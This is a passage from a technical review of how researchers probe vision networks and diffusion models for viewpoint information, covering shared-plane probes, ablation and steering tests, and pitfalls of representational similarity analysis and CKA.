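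A test on new camera paths separates the networks from the measurements only if the baseline fails it. When Ding fitted decoders on small circles and tested them on large ones, the baseline, an outline-and-shadow network, had an error of 5.6 degrees, compared with 8.4 for the PixArt-α probe. When the decoders were fitted on large circles and tested on small ones, the probe did better, with an error of 8.9 degrees compared with 13.5 for the baseline.

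### One plane for all scenes

Ding's test for a shared plane reverses the usual direction of a probe by predicting the features from the angle:

1. Subtract the blue sphere's feature vector from the red sphere's, to get a difference vector for each view.
2. For each scene and camera path, subtract the average over the views on that path. This removes whatever stays constant along the path, and leaves a centred vector h̃(α).
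3. Fit one matrix W, with d rows and two columns, to all the training scenes, so that h̃(α) ≈ W u(α), where u(α) = (cos α, sin α).
4. On new scenes, calculate R² = 1 − Σ‖h̃ − W u‖² / Σ‖h̃‖².

The two columns of W span the plane, and R² is the share of the view-related variation that the plane explains. R² ranged from 0.41 for SigLIP to 0.87 for Stable Diffusion 3. PixArt-α, DINOv2 and DiT-XL/2 were close to 0.7, while CLIP, the masked autoencoder and Stable Diffusion 1.5 were between 0.52 and 0.54. Ding chose the layer separately for the plane and for the probe, so the two sets of results often come from different layers. For Stable Diffusion 3, for example, the plane is in block 1 and the probe reads block 12.

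A plane within a single scene would be unsurprising. Any features that change smoothly with the angle, and return to their starting values after a full turn, have a Fourier series:

h̃(α) = p₁ cos α + q₁ sin α + p₂ cos 2α + q₂ sin 2α + …

The vectors p₁ and q₁ alone span a plane, but the brightness values of a few image patches would also produce one. It is more surprising that the same p₁ and q₁ work for every scene, and that the remaining terms contribute so little in the best cases.

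Even a shared plane doesn't show that a network represents an abstract angle, because, as Ding acknowledges, image cues that vary with α in the same way in every scene would also produce one. Relative size is an obvious candidate, since the nearer sphere looks larger in every scene and the ratio of the spheres' diameter to the distance between them is constant. In PixArt-α, a plane fitted to the features of either sphere alone explains only 5% of the variance, compared with 71% for the difference between the two spheres' features. We would expect this result both from a code for the relation between two objects and from features that respond to their relative size.

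The plane depends on processing inside the network. In PixArt-α, R² was 0.30 at the input, stayed below 0.5 through block 5, jumped to 0.71 at block 6 and then declined. Block 6 also gave the best fit with two other text prompts. Shuffling the angle labels reduced R² to zero. R² fell to 0.34 when Ding added new noise to each view of a scene instead of the usual shared noise.

Ding then changed one property of the scenes at a time and compared the new plane in PixArt-α with the original. Identical planes have an overlap of 1, and unrelated planes have an overlap close to 0. The overlap was 0.98 after varying the floor, 0.90 after varying the lamp and 0.48 after varying the colours. For cylinders and cubes it was 0.64 to 0.69. Ding concludes that the network places viewing direction along nearly the same two directions whatever the objects look like. This fits the results for lamps and floors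 but is too strong for shapes. The plane from the spheres explained 18 to 22% of the variance for the other shapes, while their own planes explained 32 to 35%.

### Cylinders, cubes and household objects

The probes' success outside coverage did not carry over to most other kinds of scene:

| Average error outside coverage | PixArt-α | DINOv2 | Outline-and-shadow network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 6.5 | 6.8 | 63.4 |
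| Cubes at varying angles to the pair | 9.8 | 31.7 | 79.1 |
| Cubes aligned with the pair | 34.3 | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Cylinders | 67.8 | 54.6 | 86.5 |
| Shapes, colours, floor and lamp all varied | 58.5 | 34.3 | 76.5 |
| Scanned household objects | 94.4 | 47.5 | 42.2 |

For camera positions inside the training coverage, the probes for cylinders and cubes had errors of only 1.2 to 4.1 degrees. Ding's explanation is that a probe can easily learn to rely on which surfaces of these shapes are visible. The visible portion of a cylinder's top, or the set of visible faces on an aligned cube, correlates with α among the training cameras but also changes with the camera's elevation. A probe that relies on such a cue will fail when the elevation changes.

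The explanation is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. Every view outside coverage also has an elevation absent from the training views within 10 degrees of its α, so distance from the training cameras and unfamiliar elevation always occur together. The same confound affects the positive result for spheres, though less seriously. The probe may succeed on spheres only because they have no top or faces to provide misleading cues.

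In the most realistic test, Ding placed pairs of scanned household objects on textured floors, under lighting captured from real places. Each object appeared in only one scene, at a random rotation. No shared plane fit well in any network (the highest R² was 0.14). In PixArt-α, a plane fitted to a single pair explained about a quarter of the variance along a new circle around that pair, but a plane of this kind is unsurprising. Probes fitted within one scene had errors of 2 to 3 degrees inside coverage. Outside it, the errors were 84 degrees for PixArt-α, 70 for DINOv2 and only 49 for the outline-and-shadow network.

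Two networks did much better with the scanned objects when a single probe served all scenes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an error of 6.8 degrees inside coverage and 14.4 outside, and the masked autoencoder had errors of 11.9 and 21.8. The outline-and-shadow network was poor even inside coverage, at 49.4 degrees, because the area of an outline means little when every object has a different shape. These results are arguably better evidence than the sphere results that some features hold more than simple measurements, because one linear rule had to work for new objects and new camera positions at once. They also show that a probe can extrapolate without a shared plane.

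Ding's method of fixing the centres also allows a simpler explanation here. From a raised position in line with the two objects, an upright camera would show one above the other. The camera has to roll by about 90 degrees to show them side by side, so upright objects appear to tilt in the picture as the camera circles them. A probe that relied on this tilt could work on new objects, and its task would then partly resemble the one with rotated photographs in Gopinath and colleagues' work.

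The results also depend on how much of each object the probe reads. When Ding widened the square around each object's centre from 8 to 24 pixels, error outside coverage fell from 47.5 to 28.2 degrees for DINOv2 and from 56.1 to 35.1 degrees for CLIP, while their errors inside coverage changed by less than 5 degrees. The errors of the two diffusion transformers in this test, PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3, stayed above 90 degrees at every square size.

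### Removing a property from a network

Probes and planes don't show whether a network uses what its features contain. One influential way to test this, developed for language models, is to remove the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a network that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this on what remained until no linear probe could do better than naming the most common class. They then passed the altered features to the part of BERT that predicts words.

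Deleting any part of the features may do damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Removing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while the random deletion lowered it only to 90%. A probe identified the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, but deleting this information did not hurt word prediction. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy did not predict how much the deletion affected word prediction.

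Ding applied a smaller deletion to PixArt-α at block 6. Let x be the feature vector of a token inside one of the small squares, μ its average over the training data, and P the projection onto the plane (here the part of it that belongs to that token's sphere). *Mean ablation* replaces the token's position in the plane with the average position:

x′ = x − P(x − μ)

A second edit moves the position to where the plane would put the opposite viewing direction. Since u(α + 180°) = −u(α), this *rotation* amounts to

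x′ = x + W(u(α + 180°) − u(α)) = x − 2W u(α)

For comparison, Ding applied similar edits to a random plane and to the directions outside the probe's plane along which the features vary most. The probe's plane holds 31% of the variance of each sphere's features, and it took six of these other directions to match that. Decoders fitted to unedited features then read α at later blocks, and Ding also measured how much the network's final output, its estimate of the noise, had changed:

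| Edit at block 6 | Error at block 7 | Error at last block (27) | Change in noise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7° | 7.1° | 0 |
| Ablate the probe's plane | 36.6° | 13.1° | 3.75 |
| Ablate six other directions | 8.8° | 8.2° | 14.28 |
| Ablate a random plane | 7.0° | 7.0° | 0.68 |
| Rotate within the probe's plane | 95.2° | 28.8° | 2.61 |
| Same-sized shift in a random plane | 27.1° | 11.0° | 1.71 |

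The effect is specific to the probe's plane. Ablating six other directions disturbed the network's output almost four times as much, but hardly affected how well viewing direction could be decoded. Ding concludes that information about viewing direction in later blocks passes largely through the plane.

The jump in error at block 7 is weak evidence that the network uses the deleted information. Each transformer block adds an update to the vectors it receives, so most of what is present at block 6 carries over to block 7 without further computation. Deleting the information at block 6 should therefore make it hard to read at block 7 even if the network never uses it. The error at the last block is more informative. It remained nearly twice the unedited level, so some of the later direction information did depend on the plane. But it was only 13 degrees, so the later blocks must have recovered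 much of the viewing direction from other features or from tokens that Ding did not edit. After the rotation, the direction read from the later blocks moved back towards the original direction, not the opposite one.

An ablation can also be entirely circular. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, trained linear probes to predict the distance of each image patch from a vision transformer's features, then deleted the direction w that each probe uses. The probes' errors rose by 49 to 165%, while deleting random directions changed them by less than 1% in most reported layers. But a linear probe predicts w·x + b, where x is the patch's feature vector, and after the deletion w·x is always zero. The probe therefore outputs the constant b for every patch, whether or not the network uses depth. Ding avoided this problem by measuring the effect with separate decoders at later blocks.

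In another, more useful experiment, Sanghavi took 20 pairs of photographs, copied only the depth component from one photograph's features into the other's, and applied the depth probes of later layers. Edits in the middle layers kept 76% of their effect one layer later, while edits in the early layers lost more than 95% within two layers. As in Ding's results, later layers seem to recompute the property from the rest of the features, so the effect of deleting one copy is a poor measure of how much the network relies on the property.

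### Turning the generated view

PixArt-α generates pictures, which allows a more demanding test. If the plane controls viewpoint, moving the features within it should turn the scene. Edits to depth had already worked in an earlier generator. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to read a depth map from the hidden layers of Stable Diffusion, which was trained without depth labels. The average error was 0.47, compared with at least 0.95 for the same network with random weights. The probes could read the depth map by the fifth of 15 denoising steps, when the picture still looked like noise.

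They then shifted the depth map sideways and up or down, and adjusted the hidden activations during the first three denoising steps until the probes gave the shifted map. The finished pictures followed the new map fairly closely, with a median error of 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original pictures. This is good evidence that the edited activations influence the layout of the picture. However, the comparison was with no edit, so it doesn't show how much a random edit of the same size would have changed the layout. Shifting things within the picture is also easier than showing them from another side, which requires new surfaces, shadows and perspective.

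Ding tried to turn the camera by 90 and 180 degrees. Ding first ran the sampling process backwards from a rendered picture to get a noisy version from which PixArt-α could regenerate it. This inversion worked for 8 of 16 pictures. During regeneration, Ding set the position in the plane to the new direction at blocks 2 to 12 in every denoising step. The material of the spheres, the shadows and the texture of the floor changed, but the view turned by at most 7 degrees and the relative size of the spheres hardly changed.

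In a second attempt, Ding used gradients to alter the noisy picture at each step so that a probe's output moved towards the new direction. At high strength, the output came within 10 degrees of the target, but the picture still showed the old view with recoloured spheres. The spheres made up 5% of the picture but received 42% of the gradient. The probe used only the spheres, so recolouring them was the easiest way to change its output.

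Ding's explanation is that the evidence for viewpoint is spread over the floor, shadows and background, which edits to a few tokens cannot reach. This fits the results, but the timing of the edits may also have mattered. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg found that edits late in denoising could not move objects. *DreamTour* (2026), a method for steering the camera in video generators, relies on previous evidence that camera motion emerges early, in the coarse structure of the picture. Ding made the noisy starting pictures from finished ones, so they probably already contained the old layout. The experiment therefore shows that this plane, at these tokens, does not control the view, but some other part of PixArt-α might.

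The edit may also have covered too few dimensions. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found a ring-shaped code for the direction in which a ball moves, in the hidden layers of networks trained on video. Moving the features along a single probe direction left the decoded direction of motion more than 80 degrees from the target. Moving them along all of the dozens of probe directions they had found brought it to within half a degree. They studied motion rather than viewpoint, and measured success with a decoder rather than a generated video. But the result shows that two probe directions can describe an angle well without being enough to change it.

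A probe may also find the wrong directions for an edit. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that strongly affect later computation. These probes detected concepts almost as well as ordinary ones and were much better at steering the network. This suggests that ordinary probes partly rely on directions that predict the concept but have little effect on later computation. Failed steering is even less informative when the probe hardly works, as with the pedestrians in the experiments of Theodoridis and colleagues.

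Edits that cover the whole frame can move the camera in a video generator. *Probing into Camera Control of Video Models* (2026) did this without extra training by shifting the generator's hidden representation of the picture at every position according to a displacement field. This agrees with Ding's view that controlling the camera requires changes across the picture. But the experimenters supply the geometry in the displacement field, so the result doesn't show that the generator has a compact code for viewpoint.

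### Networks that work with camera poses

Testing whether a network uses viewpoint is easier when the network outputs camera pose, meaning the camera's position and orientation. Some reconstruction networks take several pictures of a scene and output its three-dimensional shape and the camera poses. Attention heads pass information between tokens in these networks, and some of them match points between pictures. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2025) disabled those heads in three such networks, and the resulting camera poses became less consistent with the true geometry of the two views. This is stronger evidence than a change in a probe's error, because the network's output itself got worse. In one of the networks, DUSt3R, disabling whole heads often produced invalid poses, which is harder to interpret as a specific effect on geometry.

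A network can reconstruct scenes correctly without storing one camera pose and applying it everywhere. *Understanding Multi-View Transformers* (2025) looked for signs that a reconstruction network keeps a single pose synchronised across all its patches. It found that global pose information was not crucial to how the network's self-attention layers work. These layers pass information between patches of the same picture.

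*True Self-Supervised Novel View Synthesis Is Transferable* (Mitchel, Ryu and Sitzmann, 2025) proposes a strict test for networks that learn their own pose codes from video. The network extracts codes from one video and uses them to render a different scene. If the codes represent viewpoint, the camera should follow the same path in the rendered scene as in the original video. Mitchel and colleagues check this by estimating the camera path from the rendered pictures with a separate reconstruction network.

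Two earlier models, RayZer and RUST, could reproduce views of the scene their codes came from, but the same codes produced different camera paths in other scenes. Mitchel and colleagues argue that these codes described how to blend the available pictures, which is useless in a scene with different pictures. The codes from their own model, XFactor, did transfer. XFactor extracts a code from one pair of frames and must use it to render another pair that has the same camera motion but shares very little pixel content with the first. Ding's planes for scanned objects are closer to the RayZer and RUST codes, since each plane orders the views of its own pair of objects but does not carry over to another pair.

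## Comparing distances between views with representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between a system's responses to different images. In its basic form it requires no fitting, whereas the results of probes and shared planes depend partly on a fit and partly on the network. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed the method because nobody knows which unit of a network should correspond to which neuron or voxel. A table of distances avoids this problem because its rows and columns stand for images, whatever system produced the responses.

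### From feature vectors to a score

1. Choose n images, such as five views of one head, and record the feature vector of each in one layer.
2. Calculate the distance between every pair of vectors. These distances fill an n × n table, the *representational dissimilarity matrix* (RDM). The diagonal is zero and the two halves are identical, so five views give 10 different pairs.
3. Obtain a second RDM for the same images. It can come from another network or from brain recordings. It can also be a model RDM, which the experimenter writes down to express a hypothesis.
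4. List the pairs of both RDMs in the same order and correlate the two lists. This correlation is the RSA score. A rank correlation is enough if the hypothesis predicts only the order of the distances.

Step 2 requires a choice of distance. The *Euclidean distance* between feature vectors a and b is the straight-line distance, √Σ(aₖ − bₖ)², where the sum runs over the units k. The *correlation distance* is 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation between the two vectors. If one picture evokes the same pattern as another but at twice the strength, the Euclidean distance between them can be large while the correlation distance is zero. Because the correlation distance ignores strength, it can be misleading when responses are weak. Two pictures that evoke almost nothing but noise have a correlation near zero, so the correlation distance between them is near 1, as if the system distinguished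 them sharply.

An RDM contains more than the score of any one probe. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out that the full matrix of distances captures what information is available to any linear decoder, provided the distance measure keeps differences in response strength, as Euclidean distance does. RSA is therefore well suited to claims about how a layer organises viewpoint, though it can't show that the network uses viewpoint.

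### The matrices that the viewpoint codes predict

For a view-tuned code, the simplest model RDM makes distance proportional to the angle between two views. In steps of 45 degrees:

| View-tuned | Left 90° | Left 45° | Front | Right 45° | Right 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left 90° | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Left 45° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Front | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Right 45° | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
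| Right 90° | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

For a mirror-symmetric code, only the size of the rotation matters, not its direction:

| Mirror-symmetric | Left 90° | Left 45° | Front | Right 45° | Right 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left 90° | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Left 45° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Front | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Right 45° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right 90° | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The matrices differ most clearly in the top right corner, where the two profiles are the most distant pair in the first matrix and identical in the second. Over all ten pairs, the Pearson correlation between the models is −0.32. This is negative but far from −1, so a layer with both kinds of unit can partly match both models. Farzmahdi and colleagues reduce the mirror-symmetric pattern to a single index for each network layer.

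In a view-invariant code, the distance between any two views of the same person is zero. If all the views are of one person, the model representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) contains only zeros, and correlation with constant values is undefined. A test of invariance therefore needs several people, so that the model RDM has zeros between views of the same person and larger values between different people.

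Low-level image statistics also have RDMs. For mean luminance, the distance between images i and j is |μᵢ − μⱼ|. If the brightness of the left half of the picture changes linearly with head angle, its RDM is proportional to the view-tuned matrix. If the brightness of the whole picture falls steadily from the front view to both profiles, its RDM is the mirror-symmetric one. A good match to either model is therefore weak evidence of a high-level representation until the experimenter has compared it with the match to these brightness RDMs, which serve the same purpose as a baseline decoder.

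### How a strong frontal response creates mirror symmetry

Before calculating distances, researchers often subtract from each unit or voxel its mean response across all conditions. This step, called *recentering* or cocktail demeaning, can turn a view-tuned result into a mirror-symmetric one.

Suppose that g and v are two patterns of activity across many units. Each has length 1 and a mean of zero across units, and they are orthogonal, so g · v = 0. The responses to three views of a head are:

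- left profile: g + 0.1v
- front: 2g
- right profile: g − 0.1v

Suppose all views share a response pattern g, which the front view evokes twice as strongly as the profiles do. A small component v, orthogonal to g and with 0.01 times its squared length, distinguishes left from right, so the left profile evokes g + v, the right profile g − v, and the front view 2g. The two profiles then have a correlation of (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01) = 0.980, while the left profile and the front view have a correlation of 2/(2√1.01) = 0.995. The left profile is therefore more similar to the front view than to the right profile, as it would be in a view-tuned code.

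The mean of the three responses is 4g/3. Subtracting it leaves −g/3 + 0.1v for the left profile, 2g/3 for the front and −g/3 − 0.1v for the right profile. The profiles now share a negative amount of g while the front view has a positive amount, so the order reverses:

| Measure | Left and right | Left and front | Apparent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, original data | 0.980 | 0.995 | View-tuned |
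| Correlation, recentered data | 0.835 | −0.958 | Mirror-symmetric |
| Euclidean distance, original or recentered | 0.200 | 1.005 | Mirror-symmetric |

(A high correlation means that two responses are alike, and so does a low distance.)

The stronger frontal response alone causes this effect. If the front view evoked g instead of 2g, the Euclidean distances would be 0.2 between the profiles and 0.1 between the left profile and the front, a view-tuned pattern. In the recentered data, the profiles would be exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. The frontal response doesn't have to double to produce the effect. In this example, the profiles become the closest pair on both measures once the frontal response is about 17% stronger than g.

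Revsine and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. The correlation depends on the angle between two patterns as seen from the origin, and recentering moves the origin to the middle of the data. Euclidean distances don't change because recentering shifts every point by the same amount. Subtracting each pattern's own mean across units, which the Pearson correlation already does, doesn't cause this problem.

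The Euclidean result correctly reflects that many units in the example respond equally to the two profiles and differently to the front view. But these units need not encode anything about the symmetry of heads, because a uniformly stronger response to a brighter front view would produce the same result. Revsine and colleagues argue that the choice of distance and recentering explains much of the disagreement among brain-scan studies of head viewpoint.

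The original correlation isn't neutral either, since it would miss a code that consists only of differences in strength. But comparing the measures can help distinguish such a code from one in which the two profiles share a pattern. Suppose that both profiles evoke a pattern p in addition to g, and the front view evokes q instead of p, where p and q have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other and to g and v. The original correlations are then 0.990 between the profiles and 0.499 between the left profile and the front, so the code looks mirror-symmetric on every measure in the table. If mirror symmetry appears only after recentering or with Euclidean distances, a difference in response strength is the first explanation to suspect.

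### Different features, same distances

A high RSA score between two systems can also come from the choice of images. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues call this the mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022). If objects with similar shapes also have similar surface reflectance, a system that responds only to shape and one that responds only to reflectance will produce similar RDMs.

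In the simplest demonstration by Dujmović and colleagues, two systems receive points in a plane. In one system, the similarity of two points depends on the distance between them, and in the other it depends on the angle between them as seen from the origin. When the points form clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the clusters are far apart and lie in different directions, so the systems' similarity matrices correlate strongly. When the clusters are around (1, 1) and (8, 8), they are still far apart but lie in the same direction, and the correlation is low. Only the data change between the two cases, and Dujmović and colleagues call this dependence on the data the modulation effect.

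They then trained convolutional networks (VGG-16) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One network learned from the original photographs. Others learned from copies with one added pixel, whose position depended on the category. These networks classified pictures almost perfectly when the pixel was present and no better than chance when it was absent, so they had learned to use only the pixel.

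In one version, Dujmović and colleagues chose the pixel positions so that the distances between them had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the distances between categories in the ordinary network. On pictures that contained the pixels, the RSA score between the pixel network and the ordinary network was close to the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the distances between pixels were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the category distances, and when the pictures lacked the pixels.

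A similar trick worked with recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques, the last stage of the visual pathway for object recognition. The monkeys had seen 3,200 images in eight categories. When the positions of a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels followed the monkey RDM, networks that relied on the patch matched that RDM as well as a network trained on natural images did.

In these experiments the confound was designed to fit the target, which is unlikely to happen by accident. The last experiment is harder to dismiss because it placed the pixels without using the brain data. Dujmović and colleagues used 910 images of bodies, faces and inanimate objects, and put the pixels for related categories near each other, with animate apart from inanimate and faces apart from bodies. On 92 test images, networks that relied on these pixels matched the RDM from human IT cortex as closely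 as a network trained on the unaltered images did. The match was significantly worse when the pixels were placed at random. Any property that is more alike within broad categories than between them, such as colour or texture, could have the same effect.

Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge the experiments don't show that such confounds explain published results. But the later version of the argument, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), says the confounds are likely to exist in the image sets that researchers have used.

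Image properties are a more serious confound for viewpoint than for object categories, because the confound arises naturally from the order of the views. Any image property that changes steadily as the head turns will have an RDM similar to the view-tuned model's.

### Better controls and better statistics

Dujmović and colleagues still consider RSA useful for comparing data with model RDMs that express definite hypotheses, including the hypothesis that luminance drives the responses. But they object to inferring a shared mechanism when both RDMs come from complex systems and the images vary in many ways. They recommend testing on more varied images, manipulating the suspected cue, and choosing images on which rival models disagree. For example, removing the pixel was enough to reveal that the pixel networks relied on it.

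For viewpoint, the question is whether a network has a brightness code or a head-direction code, and RSA cannot help answer it if the two count as the same representation whenever their distances agree. One could defend that definition by arguing that what an internal state represents depends on its relations to other internal states, so two systems with the same RDM represent the images in the same way. Dujmović and colleagues answer that these relations change with the test images.

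The developers of RSA have mostly improved its controls and statistics. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (2021), Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, including Kriegeskorte, compared nine convolutional networks with brain scans of 24 people who viewed 62 images. Several of their choices bear on the problems above:

- They calculated brain distances by cross-validation, multiplying differences from separate scanning runs so that noise, which otherwise inflates distances, cancels on average. A frozen network usually needs no such correction, because it gives the same response every time.
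- They included an untrained copy of every network.
- They allowed each network's features to be reweighted to fit the brain data, then tested the result on different images and different people.
- They matched lighting and colour histograms across 14 of the 20 human faces, and showed all 14 in the same 30-degree view.

Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones, and reweighting improved the match by a further 124%. After training and reweighting, all nine networks did about equally well. Storrs and colleagues conclude that the networks' similarities matter more than their differences. The size of the improvement from reweighting also suggests that matching an ordinary network's unfitted score, as the pixel networks did, is a fairly undemanding test.

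However, these precautions do not remove confounds in the images. Testing on new images does not help if they contain the same confound. Comparison with an untrained copy would probably not have revealed that the pixel networks relied on the pixel either, because they learned to do so during training.

Statistical tests also need care when there are few views. The distances in an RDM are not independent, since each view contributes to several of them. The original proposal included a randomization test, which shuffles the image labels of one RDM and recalculates the score many times. Five views allow only 120 orders. Swapping left and right leaves the view-tuned model unchanged, so at least 2 of these orders give the best possible score, and p cannot fall below 0.017. For the mirror-symmetric model, at least 4 orders do, so p cannot fall below 0.033. The mirror-symmetric model also has more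 tied distances, and ordinary Spearman correlation favours models with ties. A variant called ρₐ avoids this bias by averaging over random ways of breaking the ties.

*Why "Convergent Evidence" and "Representational Similarity Analysis" Fail as Methodological Principles* (Ramirez, 2026) makes the more general objection that vision researchers treat agreement across methods and species as a principled basis for inference when it is only a heuristic. Ramirez also co-authored the paper by Revsine and colleagues, whose brightness measurements show why the objection matters here. If a monkey, a person and a network are all shown the same unevenly bright faces, agreement between their RDMs isn't independent evidence of a shared code for viewpoint.

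### Removing the similarity of the inputs

In machine learning, the usual measure for comparing two layers is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the de facto standard. Let K be the matrix of dot products between every pair of recentered feature vectors in one layer, and L the same matrix for another layer. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

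The result is 1 if the matrices are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. CKA always recenters the responses but keeps differences in their strength, so a strong frontal response affects it as it affects Euclidean distances. In the example with g and v, the CKA is 1.00 with a unit that responds only to the front view and 0.03 with a unit whose responses fall steadily from left to right. If the frontal response is g instead of 2g, these values become 0 and 1.

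CKA can also be high between networks that have learned nothing in common. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two scrambled copies of a convolutional network by adding large random numbers to its weights. On 20 photographs, the CKA between the first layers of the two copies was 0.99, compared with only 0.95 between those of the intact network and a version trained further on similar photographs. Pictures with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations even in a random layer, so both similarity matrices partly repeat the similarities among the inputs.

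Their correction subtracts these similarities before the comparison. Let K⁰ be the matrix of dot products between the pictures' pixels. For each layer, they calculate

dK = K − αK⁰, with α = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ K⁰ᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)²

This is a regression with one predictor, and dK is the part that the pixel similarities don't explain. CKA is computed between these remainders after a small adjustment that makes dK a valid matrix of dot products again. It fell to 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, so the trained pair scores higher, as expected. The same subtraction works for RSA, with squared Euclidean distances in place of dot products.

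Deconfounding helps mostly in early layers. In a larger test, Cui and colleagues tried to distinguish 50 pairs of separately trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks, deconfounded CKA identified every trained pair, while ordinary CKA identified either none or 28% of them, depending on how they made the random networks. From the fifth block on, neither version identified more than 4%. Deconfounded RSA worked well only in the first two blocks. Cui and colleagues suggest that the similarities among inputs may not simply add to those among deep features, in which case subtraction cannot separate them.

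For viewpoint, the choice of K⁰ is a more serious difficulty. The two profiles of a head have light and dark pixels in different places, so their pixel similarity can be low even when their average brightness is identical. Subtracting pixel similarities could therefore remove very little of a mirror symmetry caused by brightness. An experimenter who suspects brightness should regress out an RDM of brightness. The correction can also remove too much, because distances in a network that truly represented viewpoint would also correlate with simple image measures. The result is therefore ambiguous if a match to a viewpoint model disappears after the correction. If the match remains, that is evidence that the measures regressed out do not explain it.

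### Same information, different distances

Low scores are hard to interpret too, because networks with the same information can have different RDMs. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show this with four neurons that encode an angle x on a circle, which could be the direction of a camera around an object. Neuron i has the response

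hᵢ(x) = max(0, cos(x − θᵢ))

where the preferred angles θᵢ are 90 degrees apart. Rotating all four preferred angles by the same amount φ loses nothing, since a linear readout with suitably adjusted weights still recovers the angle perfectly.

However, the distances between test views at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees change with φ. If φ is 0, each view activates a single neuron, and every pair of views is √2 apart. If φ is 45 degrees, each view activates two neurons and shares one of them with each neighbouring view. The distance between neighbours drops to 1, while opposite views stay √2 apart. An experimenter would see four unrelated responses in the first case and a smooth code for viewpoint in the second.

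The small number of neurons exaggerates the effect. With many neurons of the same kind spread evenly around the circle, the choice of φ would hardly matter. The argument also assumes that all directions are equivalent for the task, which is reasonable for a camera circling an arbitrary object but not for heads, where the front view is special. But Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same phenomenon in networks trained to encode images, and showed that RDMs can drift during training while the network's function stays the same. Braun (2025) similarly concludes that deep networks without nonlinear steps can compute the same function with different internal representations, which give different results for RSA and linear decoding.

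In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) study superposition as another reason for low scores. A network is in superposition if it encodes n features in m units, where m is smaller than n. Its units then typically respond to mixtures of features. If the activations are y = Az, where z lists the features and A is the mixing matrix, the dot product between the responses to images i and j is zᵢᵀ(AᵀA)zⱼ, which depends on the mixing as well as the features. If two networks encode the same features but mix them independently at random, their expected RSA score is roughly m/n when m is much smaller than n, or about 0.1 for 1,000 features in 100 units.

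If few features are active at a time and m is not too small, the original features can still be recovered, so the low score does not mean that information is missing. In simulations, two networks that shared only some of their features could score higher than two that shared all of them, if the second pair was more compressed. Liu and colleagues tested real networks by training sparse autoencoders on vision encoders including DINO and CLIP. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, with only a few active at once. Alignment was higher between these features than between the raw activations, as the theory predicts. This doesn't prove superposition, because an autoencoder also discards some activity, and the networks may differ most in the part it discards.

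## Matching and retrieving views with pretrained features

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses all the distances within a set of images, while many tests in computer vision use only the shortest ones. These tests find the nearest neighbour of a patch or picture in feature space and check it against the known geometry. Like basic RSA, they need no fitted probe.

Pretrained features are commonly used for two kinds of matching that need almost opposite properties, so a network can do well at one and badly at the other. In *point matching*, the nearest neighbour of a patch on a mug's handle should be the same part of the handle in another photograph, so the features should stay the same when the viewpoint changes. In *pose retrieval*, the nearest neighbour of a picture should be the stored view with the most similar rotation, so the features have to change with viewpoint.

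### Matching points between photographs

The standard matching test comes from El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, and goes by the name Probe3D:

1. Run two photographs of an object through a frozen network, and keep the feature vector at each position on the object.
2. For each point p in the first photograph, find the nearest point q₀ and the second nearest point q₁ in the other, using the cosine distance D.
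3. Calculate r = 1 − D(p, q₀)/D(p, q₁), which is high when the best match is much closer than the runner-up. Keep the 1,000 matches with the highest r.
4. Use a scan of the object to measure how far apart the matched points really are on it. Recall is the percentage of matches that are closer than a fixed threshold.

The photographs come from NAVI, a collection of scanned objects in many settings. El Banani and colleagues grouped the pairs by the rotation between the two views, and read each network at four depths:

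| Recall on NAVI (%) | 0–30° | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (large), last block | 92.2 | 72.3 | 48.9 | 35.0 |
| DINOv2 (large), three quarters of the way through | 95.3 | 70.0 | 35.4 | 18.5 |
| Stable Diffusion, second of four stages | 91.2 | 58.9 | 25.7 | 11.1 |
| Masked autoencoder (base), three quarters | 76.9 | 43.1 | 20.3 | 11.1 |
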